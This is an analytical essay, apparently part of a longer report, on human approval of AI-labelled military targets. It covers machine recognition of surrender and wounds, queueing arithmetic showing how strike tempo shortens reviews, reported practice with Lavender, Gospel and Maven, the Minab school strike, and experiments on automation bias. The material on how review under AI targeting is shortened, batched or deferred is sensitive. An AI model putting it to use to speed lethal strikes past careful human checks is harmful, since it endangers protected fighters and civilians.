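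All 9,475 people the system labelled in the first example were enemy fighters, so it made no mistake about identity. But they included 450 of the 500 people whom the law protected. A developer who checked only whether the labelled people were fighters would miss all 450 and could still describe the system as excellent.

### Sparrow's case that surrender is hard for machines

The ordinary label contains little about a fighter's condition, so software might look for surrender or incapacity directly. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) gives the fullest argument that this is difficult. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, was writing about autonomous weapons, but a program that warns an approver would have to recognise the same things. He accepted that a machine could do this in principle, since people can, but expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

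Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify an enemy soldier by finding a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He argues that detecting that the soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands is much harder, because the machine must recognise what the soldier is doing as well as what he is. If the man on the track lays his rifle at his feet and raises his hands, he is still within half a metre of it, so the rule still marks him as an enemy soldier.

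Sparrow's larger point is that a person who surrenders has several intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, to have the enemy see this, and to make the signal so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, so an observer has to interpret them in context. The observer must also consider whether the surrender is a trick. If a machine spares everyone who raises their hands, enemy soldiers could raise theirs whenever it approaches and resume fighting when it leaves.

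Surrender is more complicated when a drone can't take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to a machine may be entitled to rejoin the fighting if no unit collects them within a reasonable time. Their enemies might then start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Sparrow's point about perception is more outdated than the rest of his argument. In 2015 he could say that even the best systems couldn't reliably recognize objects from a moving machine in natural light. The ATRACT team could start with an existing detector and adapt it to aerial footage of soldiers. But reliably detecting a person doesn't establish what his raised arm means.

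### Wood's reply

Wood (2026), who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a machine wouldn't have to read minds to recognise surrender. Wood points out that Article 41 protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the person surrendering has to make the intention plain and the attacker doesn't have to guess at it. The usual gestures also tend to remove the ability to do harm, since a man who has laid down his weapon and raised his hands can't fire it. Wood concludes that machines can reliably recognise such patterns and that some existing weapons already do.

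The legal point weakens Sparrow's argument in the easiest cases. To flag a lone soldier with his hands up and his rifle on the ground, software needs to find the hands and the rifle, not work out what he is thinking. The legal point is less help when the signal is ambiguous, as with a white cloth that some armies read as surrender and others as a request to talk.

Wood's evidence that machines can already do this is much weaker. He relies on two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry systems, and writes only that these "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. Such a claim doesn't show how often the systems miss a surrender, and a fixed gun facing a border has an easier view than a drone circling over a track.

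Wood argues that how far attackers should recognise incapacity depends on their situation. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look straight at the enemy, so they are legally expected to notice more than the crew of a fast jet making repeated passes. Attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and distance can excuse a mistake. He would apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting limit what they can recognise.

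That may be fair to the jet's crew, but it is a weaker excuse for a command whose drone can circle for an hour. Wood also limits his argument in a footnote. A weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy fighter would be unlawful, so he thinks autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal way to recognise people who are out of combat. Otherwise, they would have to be used in a way that can't kill those wounded by a first attack, such as for single strikes.

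Wood's main example shows why that footnote matters. A small armed drone enters an enemy headquarters and recognises soldiers by their combat dress. He expects it to kill every soldier inside and three to five civilians, whereas a bomb would kill everyone in the building. He makes a strong case that the drone is better for the civilians. But if the drone selects soldiers by their dress alone, it will also select a soldier who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands.

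### Software that can only call off an attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose minimally-just autonomy, in which AI averts attacks on protected symbols, sites and signals of surrender. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, develop the idea by contrasting a maximally just machine, which would have to work out everything that is ethically permissible in war, with a minimally just one, which deals only with what is forbidden. The minimally just machine could recognise a red cross or basic signs of surrender, and perhaps some people who are out of combat for other reasons, without ever having to decide that someone may be killed.

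This is a much smaller task, and ordinary software can do some of it. Devitt and colleagues show a standard detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. In pictures from trials by two Australian companies, a similar program labels a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands in the air and a rifle lying apart from them. The pictures are highly magnified examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also look for a sequence in which a person holds a gun, discards it and then raises his hands, which would give the approver more evidence than a single pose.

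A warning of this kind could be useful even if it were often wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among the same 10,000 fighters the software flags 80% of those out of combat and 5% of the active ones. It correctly flags 400 fighters and wrongly flags 475. About 46% of flagged fighters are therefore out of combat, compared with 5% of all fighters, so the approver has good reason to look longer at each of them. Among the 9,125 fighters without a flag, 100 are out of combat, or about 1.1%. A missing flag therefore lowers the chance that a fighter is out of combat, but it isn't enough to justify an attack.

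The false flags delay 475 attacks that would have been lawful. Devitt and colleagues accept that software will sometimes call off a strike by mistake, and suggest new rules against deliberately causing such errors. A circling drone can often wait, but troops under fire may not be able to. A false flag also does less harm if the software only prompts the approver to look again than if it blocks the strike.

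Another approach is to have the protected person send a signal. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) distinguishes signals that the protected person or unit transmits from emblems and gestures that the attacker must recognise. Devitt and colleagues suggest that radio beacons or text messages might have saved Iraqi soldiers who wanted to surrender in 1991. Because beacons can be misused, *A next generation protective emblem* (2024) considers encryption and authentication. A beacon would also do little to protect the man by the ditch if he lost consciousness before switching it on.

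A cruder solution is to narrow the target profile to people who are firing. Sparrow discusses a proposal along these lines by John Canning, an early participant in the US debate on autonomous weapons. Somebody who is firing has clearly not surrendered, so the software needs no category for surrender. Sparrow objects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near, which would be lawful and would remove much of the weapon's military value. The rule would work well for the man by the ditch, however, because he would get no label as long as he lay still.

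### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of how often software recognises surrender or incapacity in fighters who might come under attack, though armies and companies may have secret results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models on their choice of targets, using the law of war and limits on civilian harm, but choosing lawfully between described targets is a different skill from recognising a wounded man in a video. Conn and colleagues' list of questions for testers includes whether the system can tell that a person is out of action, wounded or surrendering, but they report no results.

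The ATRACT experiment provides the closest evidence, though it concerns medical triage. The team's software identified the cadets' actions correctly in 71.4% of cases from video alone. The team's own model reached 85.7% with readings from body-worn sensors, adjusted to resemble those of real patients. Enemy soldiers would not be wearing an army's sensors, so the video-only figure is the relevant one for targeting. The software recognised every collapse but mistook arm injuries for collapses, and it relied partly on features of the background when judging arm injuries.

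Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a very small test. If the team used seven clips, the difference between 71.4% and 85.7% is one clip. The experiment shows that software can detect some signs of injury in drone video of healthy people who are acting, but we can't use it to estimate how the same software would perform on the farm track.

People also disagree about how good such software would have to be. Sparrow describes three possible standards: it might have to do as well as soldiers actually do in war, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He leaves the choice open, but the lowest standard is attractive because a machine that exceeded it would save lives. Applying that standard would first require measuring how often soldiers recognise people who are out of combat, and such measurements are as scarce for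 soldiers as for software.

Sparrow also considers the arrangement on the farm track, in which a machine needs a person's permission to attack. He says the machine must request permission before every attack. If it did so only when it detected a possible surrender, it would not request permission when it had wrongly ruled one out. An arrangement with a human in the loop meets that condition. He also objects that the tempo of battle may leave people too little time to make good decisions.

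## How the arrival rate of labels limits the time for each review

Sparrow's worry about the tempo of battle is partly a matter of arithmetic. The time available for each review depends on how many labels arrive per hour (the arrival rate, *L*), how many approvers are on duty (*c*) and how many hours a careful review takes (*s*). Together these give the load on the approvers:

load = *L* × *s* ÷ *c*

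At a load of 1, careful reviews would fill every minute of the shift. Above 1, the approvers don't have enough time to review every label carefully.

Suppose 120 labels an hour reach a command post with four approvers, and a careful review takes five minutes. Reviewing every label carefully would take 600 minutes each hour, but the approvers have only 240 minutes between them, so the load is 2.5 times their capacity. They can review 48 labels carefully and leave 72 unreviewed, or they can give each label two minutes.

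If reviewers leave 72 labels unreviewed, nobody strikes those fighters as long as a human is in the loop, but with a human on the loop, the system may strike all 72 before anyone has looked at them properly.

If they choose an average of two minutes per case, they could spend one minute on each of 100 easy cases and seven on each of 20 hard ones, which also takes 240 minutes. But they would have to know which cases were hard before studying them. The man by the ditch has the same label as his two companions, so an approver who sorted by label would probably put him among the easy cases. The warning software that Devitt and colleagues propose could help identify the hard ones.

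### Waiting starts before overload

Labels can pile up even when the load is below 1, because they arrive unevenly. A drone may see nobody for half an hour and then a whole platoon. The standard model of a queue with a single server assumes that labels arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that one approver takes the cases in order. The average wait before a review begins is then:

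average wait = *s* × load ÷ (1 − load)

With five-minute reviews and a load of 90%, the average wait is 5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 45 minutes, nine times the length of a review. Labels wait this long even though the approver gets fewer than 11 an hour and is idle for a tenth of her shift.

| Load on one approver | Labels per hour | Average wait | Labels that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes | 18% |
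| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes | 54% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes | 74% |
| 95% | 11.4 | 95 minutes | 86% |

If the three soldiers on the farm track will reach a wood in ten minutes, an approver at 90% load will probably review their label too late.

This crude model assumes that every label waits until someone reviews it, whereas real targets move out of reach and a sensible team would take urgent cases first. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 90% load would be half as long. With four approvers sharing one queue at that load, the average wait would be only about ten minutes. But labels tend to arrive in bursts during battles, which makes waits longer than the model predicts. Under any of these assumptions, a team that is busy nearly all the time will be slow to respond.

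A commander who wants to catch fleeting targets therefore needs approvers who are often idle, which may be hard to justify when other posts are understaffed. Shortening the reviews is more tempting, even though the team could in principle review every label carefully.

The label also becomes more out of date during the wait, but this matters less if the approver can replay the video. If she can, a 45-minute delay gives her more evidence about the man's condition than she would have had if she had reviewed the label immediately.

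### Four ways to reduce the load

An organisation with too many labels to review can add staff, drop labels, shorten reviews or approve in batches. In the example with 120 labels an hour, each of these could reduce the load from 2.5 to 0.83, but they give the approver very different amounts of time for each fighter.

| Response | Change needed | Review time for each fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 12 approvers instead of 4 | 5 minutes |
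| Drop labels | 40 labels an hour instead of 120 | 5 minutes for 40 fighters, none for the other 80 |
| Shorten reviews | 100 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 100 seconds |
| Approve in batches | One 5-minute review for every 3 fighters | 5 minutes shared by 3 fighters |

Adding staff is the only response that preserves both the number of labels and the time to review each one. It helps less with checking a fighter's condition if the approvers share a drone, because the crew can't circle lower over different fields for 12 people at once. The new approvers also need to know what a surrender or a disabling wound looks like from above.

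Dropping labels protects fighters who are out of combat as long as a human must approve each strike, but the commander loses targets. The way the team chooses which labels to keep also matters, because if it favours targets that are easy to hit, a man lying still will move up the list.

A shorter review will probably cut the check on a fighter's condition before the check on his identity. The evidence of identity is often in the file already, and an experienced approver can read it quickly. But her experience doesn't shorten the time it takes for a motionless man to show his condition. If his hands come into view after two minutes, she will miss them in a 100-second review.

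If the approver accepts the labels on all three soldiers as a batch, she makes no separate decision about the man by the ditch, however long she looks.

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes a batch review in which an Israeli unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. The unit's software counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and compared the number of people still in the district with the number who normally lived there. If this put a building's occupancy at 25% or less, the screen showed green and the case could go to a commander. A soldier in the unit objected that the method missed children without phones and phones with dead batteries. He thought calling people to see whether they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

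### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known report of very short reviews also comes from Gaza and concerns Lavender, the program that reportedly labelled people from records. Fortune (2024), citing the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. In the original article by Yuval Abraham, excerpted in Longreads (2024), one source claimed to spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

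The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the newspapers' description of its methods in a reply to the Guardian. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions. The IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with the account of three people familiar with the systems, who told The Washington Post that Lavender scored how likely someone was to belong to a militant group.

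Dwoskin gives quite different review times, reporting that vetting one recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and many of its analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from Gospel, a program that proposes buildings and other sites. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

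The investigation only partly supports them. Two of Dwoskin's sources said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Another said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, as the +972 source also described. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Review time probably varied a great deal between units and from week to week, so one analyst may have spent hours on a case while another spent 20 seconds.

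Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, reconciles the two sides in a similar way in *Expedient or Reckless?*. He argues that the military describes how the process should work, while the newspapers' sources describe how people used the tools. He also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. But that is weak evidence for the figure, and all the accounts of very short reviews come from unnamed people. Fortune could not verify the +972 account, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that outsiders can't fully check such claims without access to the military's systems.

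The length of the list alone can't explain why analysts would spend only 20 seconds on a name. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Five-minute reviews would take about 3,100 hours, but if 50 of the 300 soldiers had worked on the list at any one time, they would have finished in less than three days. If every name had needed five hours, the same 50 people would have taken about five months. The figure of 50 is a guess, and the soldiers had other work, but commanders could still have allowed several minutes per name by waiting a few days.

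Elliott uses strike figures to argue that the lawyers reviewing targets were overloaded. By the IDF's count, it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time and finds it implausible that so few could keep up diligent review. At that rate, they would have had nearly 17 minutes for each target. That seems short for a new target, though perhaps not for a rocket site that the lawyers had checked before the war. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated a much higher peak of about two targets a minute, which would have left the ten lawyers at most five minutes for each.

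A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment under Elliott's article that not every target file requires a lawyer. Cox, who had reviewed thousands of files, called full legal review a best practice when feasible, but preferred to train commanders to recognize doubtful cases and bring them to him. Elliott agreed that troops in danger may need quick decisions, but replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so many of the early targets were probably not urgent. The dispute depends on how many of the 3,600 targets could have waited, and the military has not published that number.

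An Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation.

None of these accounts describes a check for surrender or disabling wounds. A man recovering at home from a bullet wound would pass a check that he is male, and a second piece of intelligence might only confirm that he had belonged to Hamas. Some soldiers in Dwoskin's investigation worried that nobody had confirmed that people were still active members. This was the closest anyone came to asking whether a target could still fight, but an active member can be too badly wounded to do so.

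More time might not have solved this. The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post said that the IDF obtained real-time photos of people in their homes and used facial recognition to match them with known Hamas members. Such a photo could have shown that a man was bedridden or had lost a leg. As he described it, the analysts used the photos only to identify who was there.

### Maven and the tempo in Iran

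The United States has published more about how fast its targeting has become than about how long people spend on each review. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. About 20 people using Maven performed comparably to the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and needed more than 2,000 support staff.

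Most of the 2,000 earlier staff presumably gathered, moved and checked information so that a much smaller group could decide, which means that 20 approvers did not replace 2,000 approvers. If the number of people with authority to approve stayed the same, each might have as much time as before. But the larger staff also had more people who could notice something wrong before a strike was approved, such as an analyst who had watched the target for an hour and seen him fall.

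In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, an average of about one every 86 seconds. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, presents this figure as the time per targeting decision. The interval between strikes would equal the review time only if one person had approved every strike, one after another, during those 24 hours. Ten people working in parallel could have spent more than 14 minutes on each strike, and staff may have studied many of the targets for days beforehand.

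The figure could also overstate the time available for each review, because it counts only the strikes. Approvers also spend time on labels they reject. If they had rejected half of all proposals, they would have reviewed more than 2,000 that day. Calculating the actual load would require the number of proposals, the number of approvers and the share of targets that staff had reviewed before the war. No official has released these.

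Accounts also differ on how much of the list came from software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged that Maven helped identify high-priority targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps point out places of interest to intelligence officers but doesn't create targets directly. The difference may be small in practice for an approver, who gets a list of proposed targets either way.

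The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. He described who decides, but his statement would be equally true whether the approver had 20 seconds or 20 minutes for each review.

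### The school in Minab

The strike on an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab took place on 28 February, the first day of the war. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media had first reported more child deaths.

The main error, which is fairly well documented, was that US intelligence still listed the school as a military site. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, that the school was inside the same compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed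 changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

AI's role in the Minab school strike is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The platform they used to develop targets had built-in alerts.

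By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were attributing a larger role to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's report that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

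The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. One would mean that staff ignored alerts the platform was showing, and the other that they relied on Maven for a warning it never gave. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different system or covered only some of the outdated records, but this is unclear from the public reports.

The Pentagon has not confirmed that AI played any role in the error. In October, an official told The Straits Times that the investigation was ongoing, although others said it had been nearly complete for months. The best-supported explanation is an outdated record and a failure to check it. Officials who described unpublished findings said that reliance on AI contributed, in that people expected software to catch a mistake. The available reports don't establish that software chose the school by itself.

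The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault at the start of the war had left less time to finalise targets. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on reporting by ProPublica, says that Central Command had cut its team for this work from ten people to one and restored only a handful of positions during the operations in Iran. These changes raised *L* and reduced *c* in the load formula.

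But slower reviews alone might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. An approver could have studied the database entry for an hour and still concluded that the site was military. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for other evidence, such as the analyst's note or the new walls.

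The error at Minab concerned what a building was, so it isn't evidence about fighters who are out of combat. But comparing the two cases suggests that the check on a fighter's condition is at greater risk of error. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and pictures of the playground were available all that time. The man by the ditch may have been out of combat for only a minute, so no earlier file could show this.

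### When faster sorting leaves more time

Automation could plausibly improve human review. Kahn writes that software can handle technical details and let people spend more of their time on higher-level choices, including whether a strike complies with the law. The Washington Post quotes a former Israeli military leader who said that the new tools compressed a week of work into 30 minutes. An analyst who no longer has to search years of satellite pictures could spend some of the time saved checking whether the result is right. The IDF told the newspaper that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate.

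The effect on review time is easy to calculate. Suppose the four approvers also gather the evidence for each case. Before they have the software, each case takes 15 minutes of gathering and 5 minutes of judgment, so the team can handle 12 cases an hour. The software then cuts gathering to one minute. If *g* is the gathering time in minutes, the time left for judging each case is:

minutes of judgment per case = 60 × *c* ÷ *L* − *g*

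| Cases per hour | Gathering time per case | Time left to judge each case |
|---|---|---|
| 12, without the software | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12, with the software | 1 minute | 19 minutes |
| 40, with the software | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 120, with the software | 1 minute | 1 minute |

At the old pace, the software gives the approver nearly four times as long to judge each case, so she could watch the man by the ditch for a quarter of an hour. The team could instead more than triple its pace without reducing the time for judging each case. But above 40 cases an hour, each approver has less time per case than she had without the software, even though the software works as promised.

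The argument therefore holds only if the organisation doesn't use all the saved time for more targets. It can also lose the benefit by cutting staff. If cases still arrived at 12 an hour but only one approver remained, she would have four minutes to judge each case, which is less than before.

Published figures suggest that armies have used much of the saved time to strike more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that before the military introduced Gospel, analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the software then generated 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote in a book that AI would remove the "human bottleneck" in wartime. Both men were promoting the technology, so Kohavi's numbers may overstate its effect. But they presented the larger number of targets as its main benefit, and Kurilla described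 the US system in similar terms.

There is also a humanitarian argument for generating more targets. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that if Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities faster, the war will be shorter and fewer people will die. This could justify a higher tempo of lawful strikes, but it doesn't permit the approver to strike a fighter who is out of combat, because Article 41 makes no exception for attacks that might shorten a war.

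Software could also do part of the checking. War on the Rocks proposes an adversarial AI that would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before anyone approved it. After the Minab strike, according to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed. If such a tool can detect when a database entry contradicts a recent picture, it may catch errors that no approver would have time to find.

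These checks take time as well. The War on the Rocks commentary concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. In the example with 40 cases an hour, an approver has six minutes for each, including one for gathering information. If she spends four minutes finding out why the software chose the target, she has one minute left to look at the man. A minimum review time would guarantee her the six minutes, but she could still spend most of them on the software's reasoning.

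In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau writes that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers examine the proposed strike and a commander makes the final decision. He rejects the idea that forces approve strikes in seconds without real review. Elliott cites a similar account of the Israeli process by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that legal advisers and senior intelligence officers examine the software's recommendations. Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes reject the recommendations.

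Dividing the hours in a day by the number of strikes can underestimate the time spent reviewing each target, because several people can work on different targets at once and a planned target may have received hours of attention before its turn came. Several stages of review can also catch more errors than one. If each of three reviewers missed 30% of errors, independently of the others, fewer than 3% would get past all three.

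That calculation fails if the reviewers all rely on the same record. They would then tend to miss the same errors, and nearly 30% of them might get through. Fecteau believes that reviewers validated the Minab target with satellite images and intelligence reviews. If he is right, several stages of review failed to correct the outdated entry. He also warns that AI recommendations can encourage people to agree with the software instead of challenging it.

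Earlier stages of review help even less with a fighter's present condition. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander may spend three days reviewing an attack on a trench and correctly conclude that enemy soldiers hold it. If artillery hits the trench on the morning of the attack and some of the soldiers crawl out wounded, only the people watching at that point can see this. The hours that software saved during planning will therefore help the wounded soldiers only if the command gives some of that time to whoever makes the final check before the strike.

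## How people judge a target that a machine has already labelled

More time at the final check protects a wounded fighter only if the approver is willing to disagree with the label. She could watch live video for fifteen minutes and still approve the strike because the software had labelled the man a threat. Researchers have measured how often people defer to a machine's judgement, but none of the experiments in this section asked participants to judge whether a fighter was out of combat. Participants judged aircraft, symbols on photographs, simulated soldiers and moral dilemmas, so the results apply to the farm track case only by analogy.

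### How many errors a second check removes

Suppose software labels 1,000 people as threats and is wrong about 100 of them. If approvers accept nine in ten of the wrong labels, 90 errors remain, or 9% of all labels. If they accept three in ten, 30 errors remain, or 3%. Both groups of approvers use the same software, and both arrangements have a human in the loop. If *m* is the share of labels that are wrong and *a* is the share of wrong labels that approvers accept, then:

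errors remaining = *m* × *a*

In the earlier example of 10,000 enemy fighters, the software gave threat labels to 450 of the 500 who were out of combat. Approvers would approve strikes on 405 of these protected people if they accepted nine in ten of the labels, and on 135 if they accepted three in ten.

A low *a* is a sign of good judgment only if the approver still accepts most labels on active fighters.

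How low *a* can go depends on whether the approver and the software make the same mistakes. Suppose a quarter of wounded men lie so that the camera can't see the wound. The approver misses 90% of these men and 10% of the other wounded, or 30% overall. If her errors were unrelated to the software's, she would also miss 30 of the 100 wrong labels. But the software is also more likely to mislabel men whose wounds are hidden, so they might make up half of its errors instead of a quarter. She would then miss 45 of the 50 men with hidden wounds and 5 of the other 50, for a total of 50 wrong labels.

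In that example, she made the same mistake as the software because both relied on the same misleading picture, not because she deferred to the software. The label can cause further errors by leading her to drop a correct judgment of her own. Hiding the label until she has made up her mind would help prevent those further errors, but not the ones caused by a misleading picture.

People and software may fail on different cases. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people notice features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. If anyone could, they say, developers would probably have put those rules into the software already. They imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users couldn't have predicted. A reviewer looks at the video, sees no weapon and dismisses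 the alert.

That reviewer can easily see that the label is wrong, because the video plainly contradicts it. The man by the ditch, however, really is an enemy soldier with a rifle, so an approver who checks the label against the picture will find that it fits. Wood and Rebera recognise that a targeting system may correctly identify combatants and still miss reasons for not attacking them. They also accept that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene, for instance because she doesn't understand the system or is prone to automation bias.

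### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten scored rounds. In the easier rounds, they had 10 seconds and the picture was partly obscured. In the harder ones, they had 7 seconds and one of the three features was completely hidden.

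Participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They also varied whether the advice was right, and in some rounds they gave no advice.

| Result | Young members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
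| Changed their answer after advice, according to the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

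The paper gives two sets of switching rates and doesn't explain why they differ. In each group, the rate in the text is about half the rate in the tables. The rates in the text may cover only some of the switches, such as those in the easier rounds, but this is a guess. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public did.

The two rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The 9.0% figure is 143 out of 1,592 rounds, and that total matches the number of easier rounds in which the public received any AI advice. The advice was right in roughly half of them, which lowers the rate. The model uses only the rounds with wrong advice, so its estimates are about twice as high. They are also more useful, because they measure how often people follow a wrong label. Their 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the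 cadets.

Kahn and colleagues treat failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct automated output. They conclude that this aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. But the figures of 45.1% and 44.4% also appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, participants left their answer unchanged in about nine in ten of the rounds where the advice was correct. Many of them had presumably already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues report that they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The result is therefore weak evidence that officers distrust good advice.

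The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing. In the statistical model, which adjusts for practice scores, those scores don't predict who followed wrong advice. That counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

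A rough calculation separates participants' own mistakes from the influence of the advice, assuming they did as well in the easier scored rounds as in practice. In 100 rounds with wrong advice, the cadets would have started with the wrong answer in 23 and switched to it because of the advice in about 8 more, for a total of about 31. Members of the public would have started with the wrong answer in about 48 and switched to it in about 18 more, for a total of about 66. On these assumptions, deference to the machine caused only about a quarter of the wrong acceptances in either group, and people's own misreading of the aircraft caused the rest.

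The true share of their own mistakes may have been higher, because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit. If the same pattern held for wounded fighters, an army that eliminated automation bias would still approve most of the wrongful strikes. To prevent those strikes, its approvers would also have to get better at recognising someone who can no longer fight.

### Whether training explains the difference

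Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, but concede they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, yet neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice in the statistical model. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and the year of the test. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who took part, for a small amount of course credit, may have been the more conscientious ones.

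The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. The paper presents the cadets' response as good judgment, because people should rely more on a system that has passed more tests. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other. The cadets were responding to its reputation, which is a sound guide in the field only if the system has earned it on the same task. A program with excellent results in finding soldiers may never have been tested on wounded ones.

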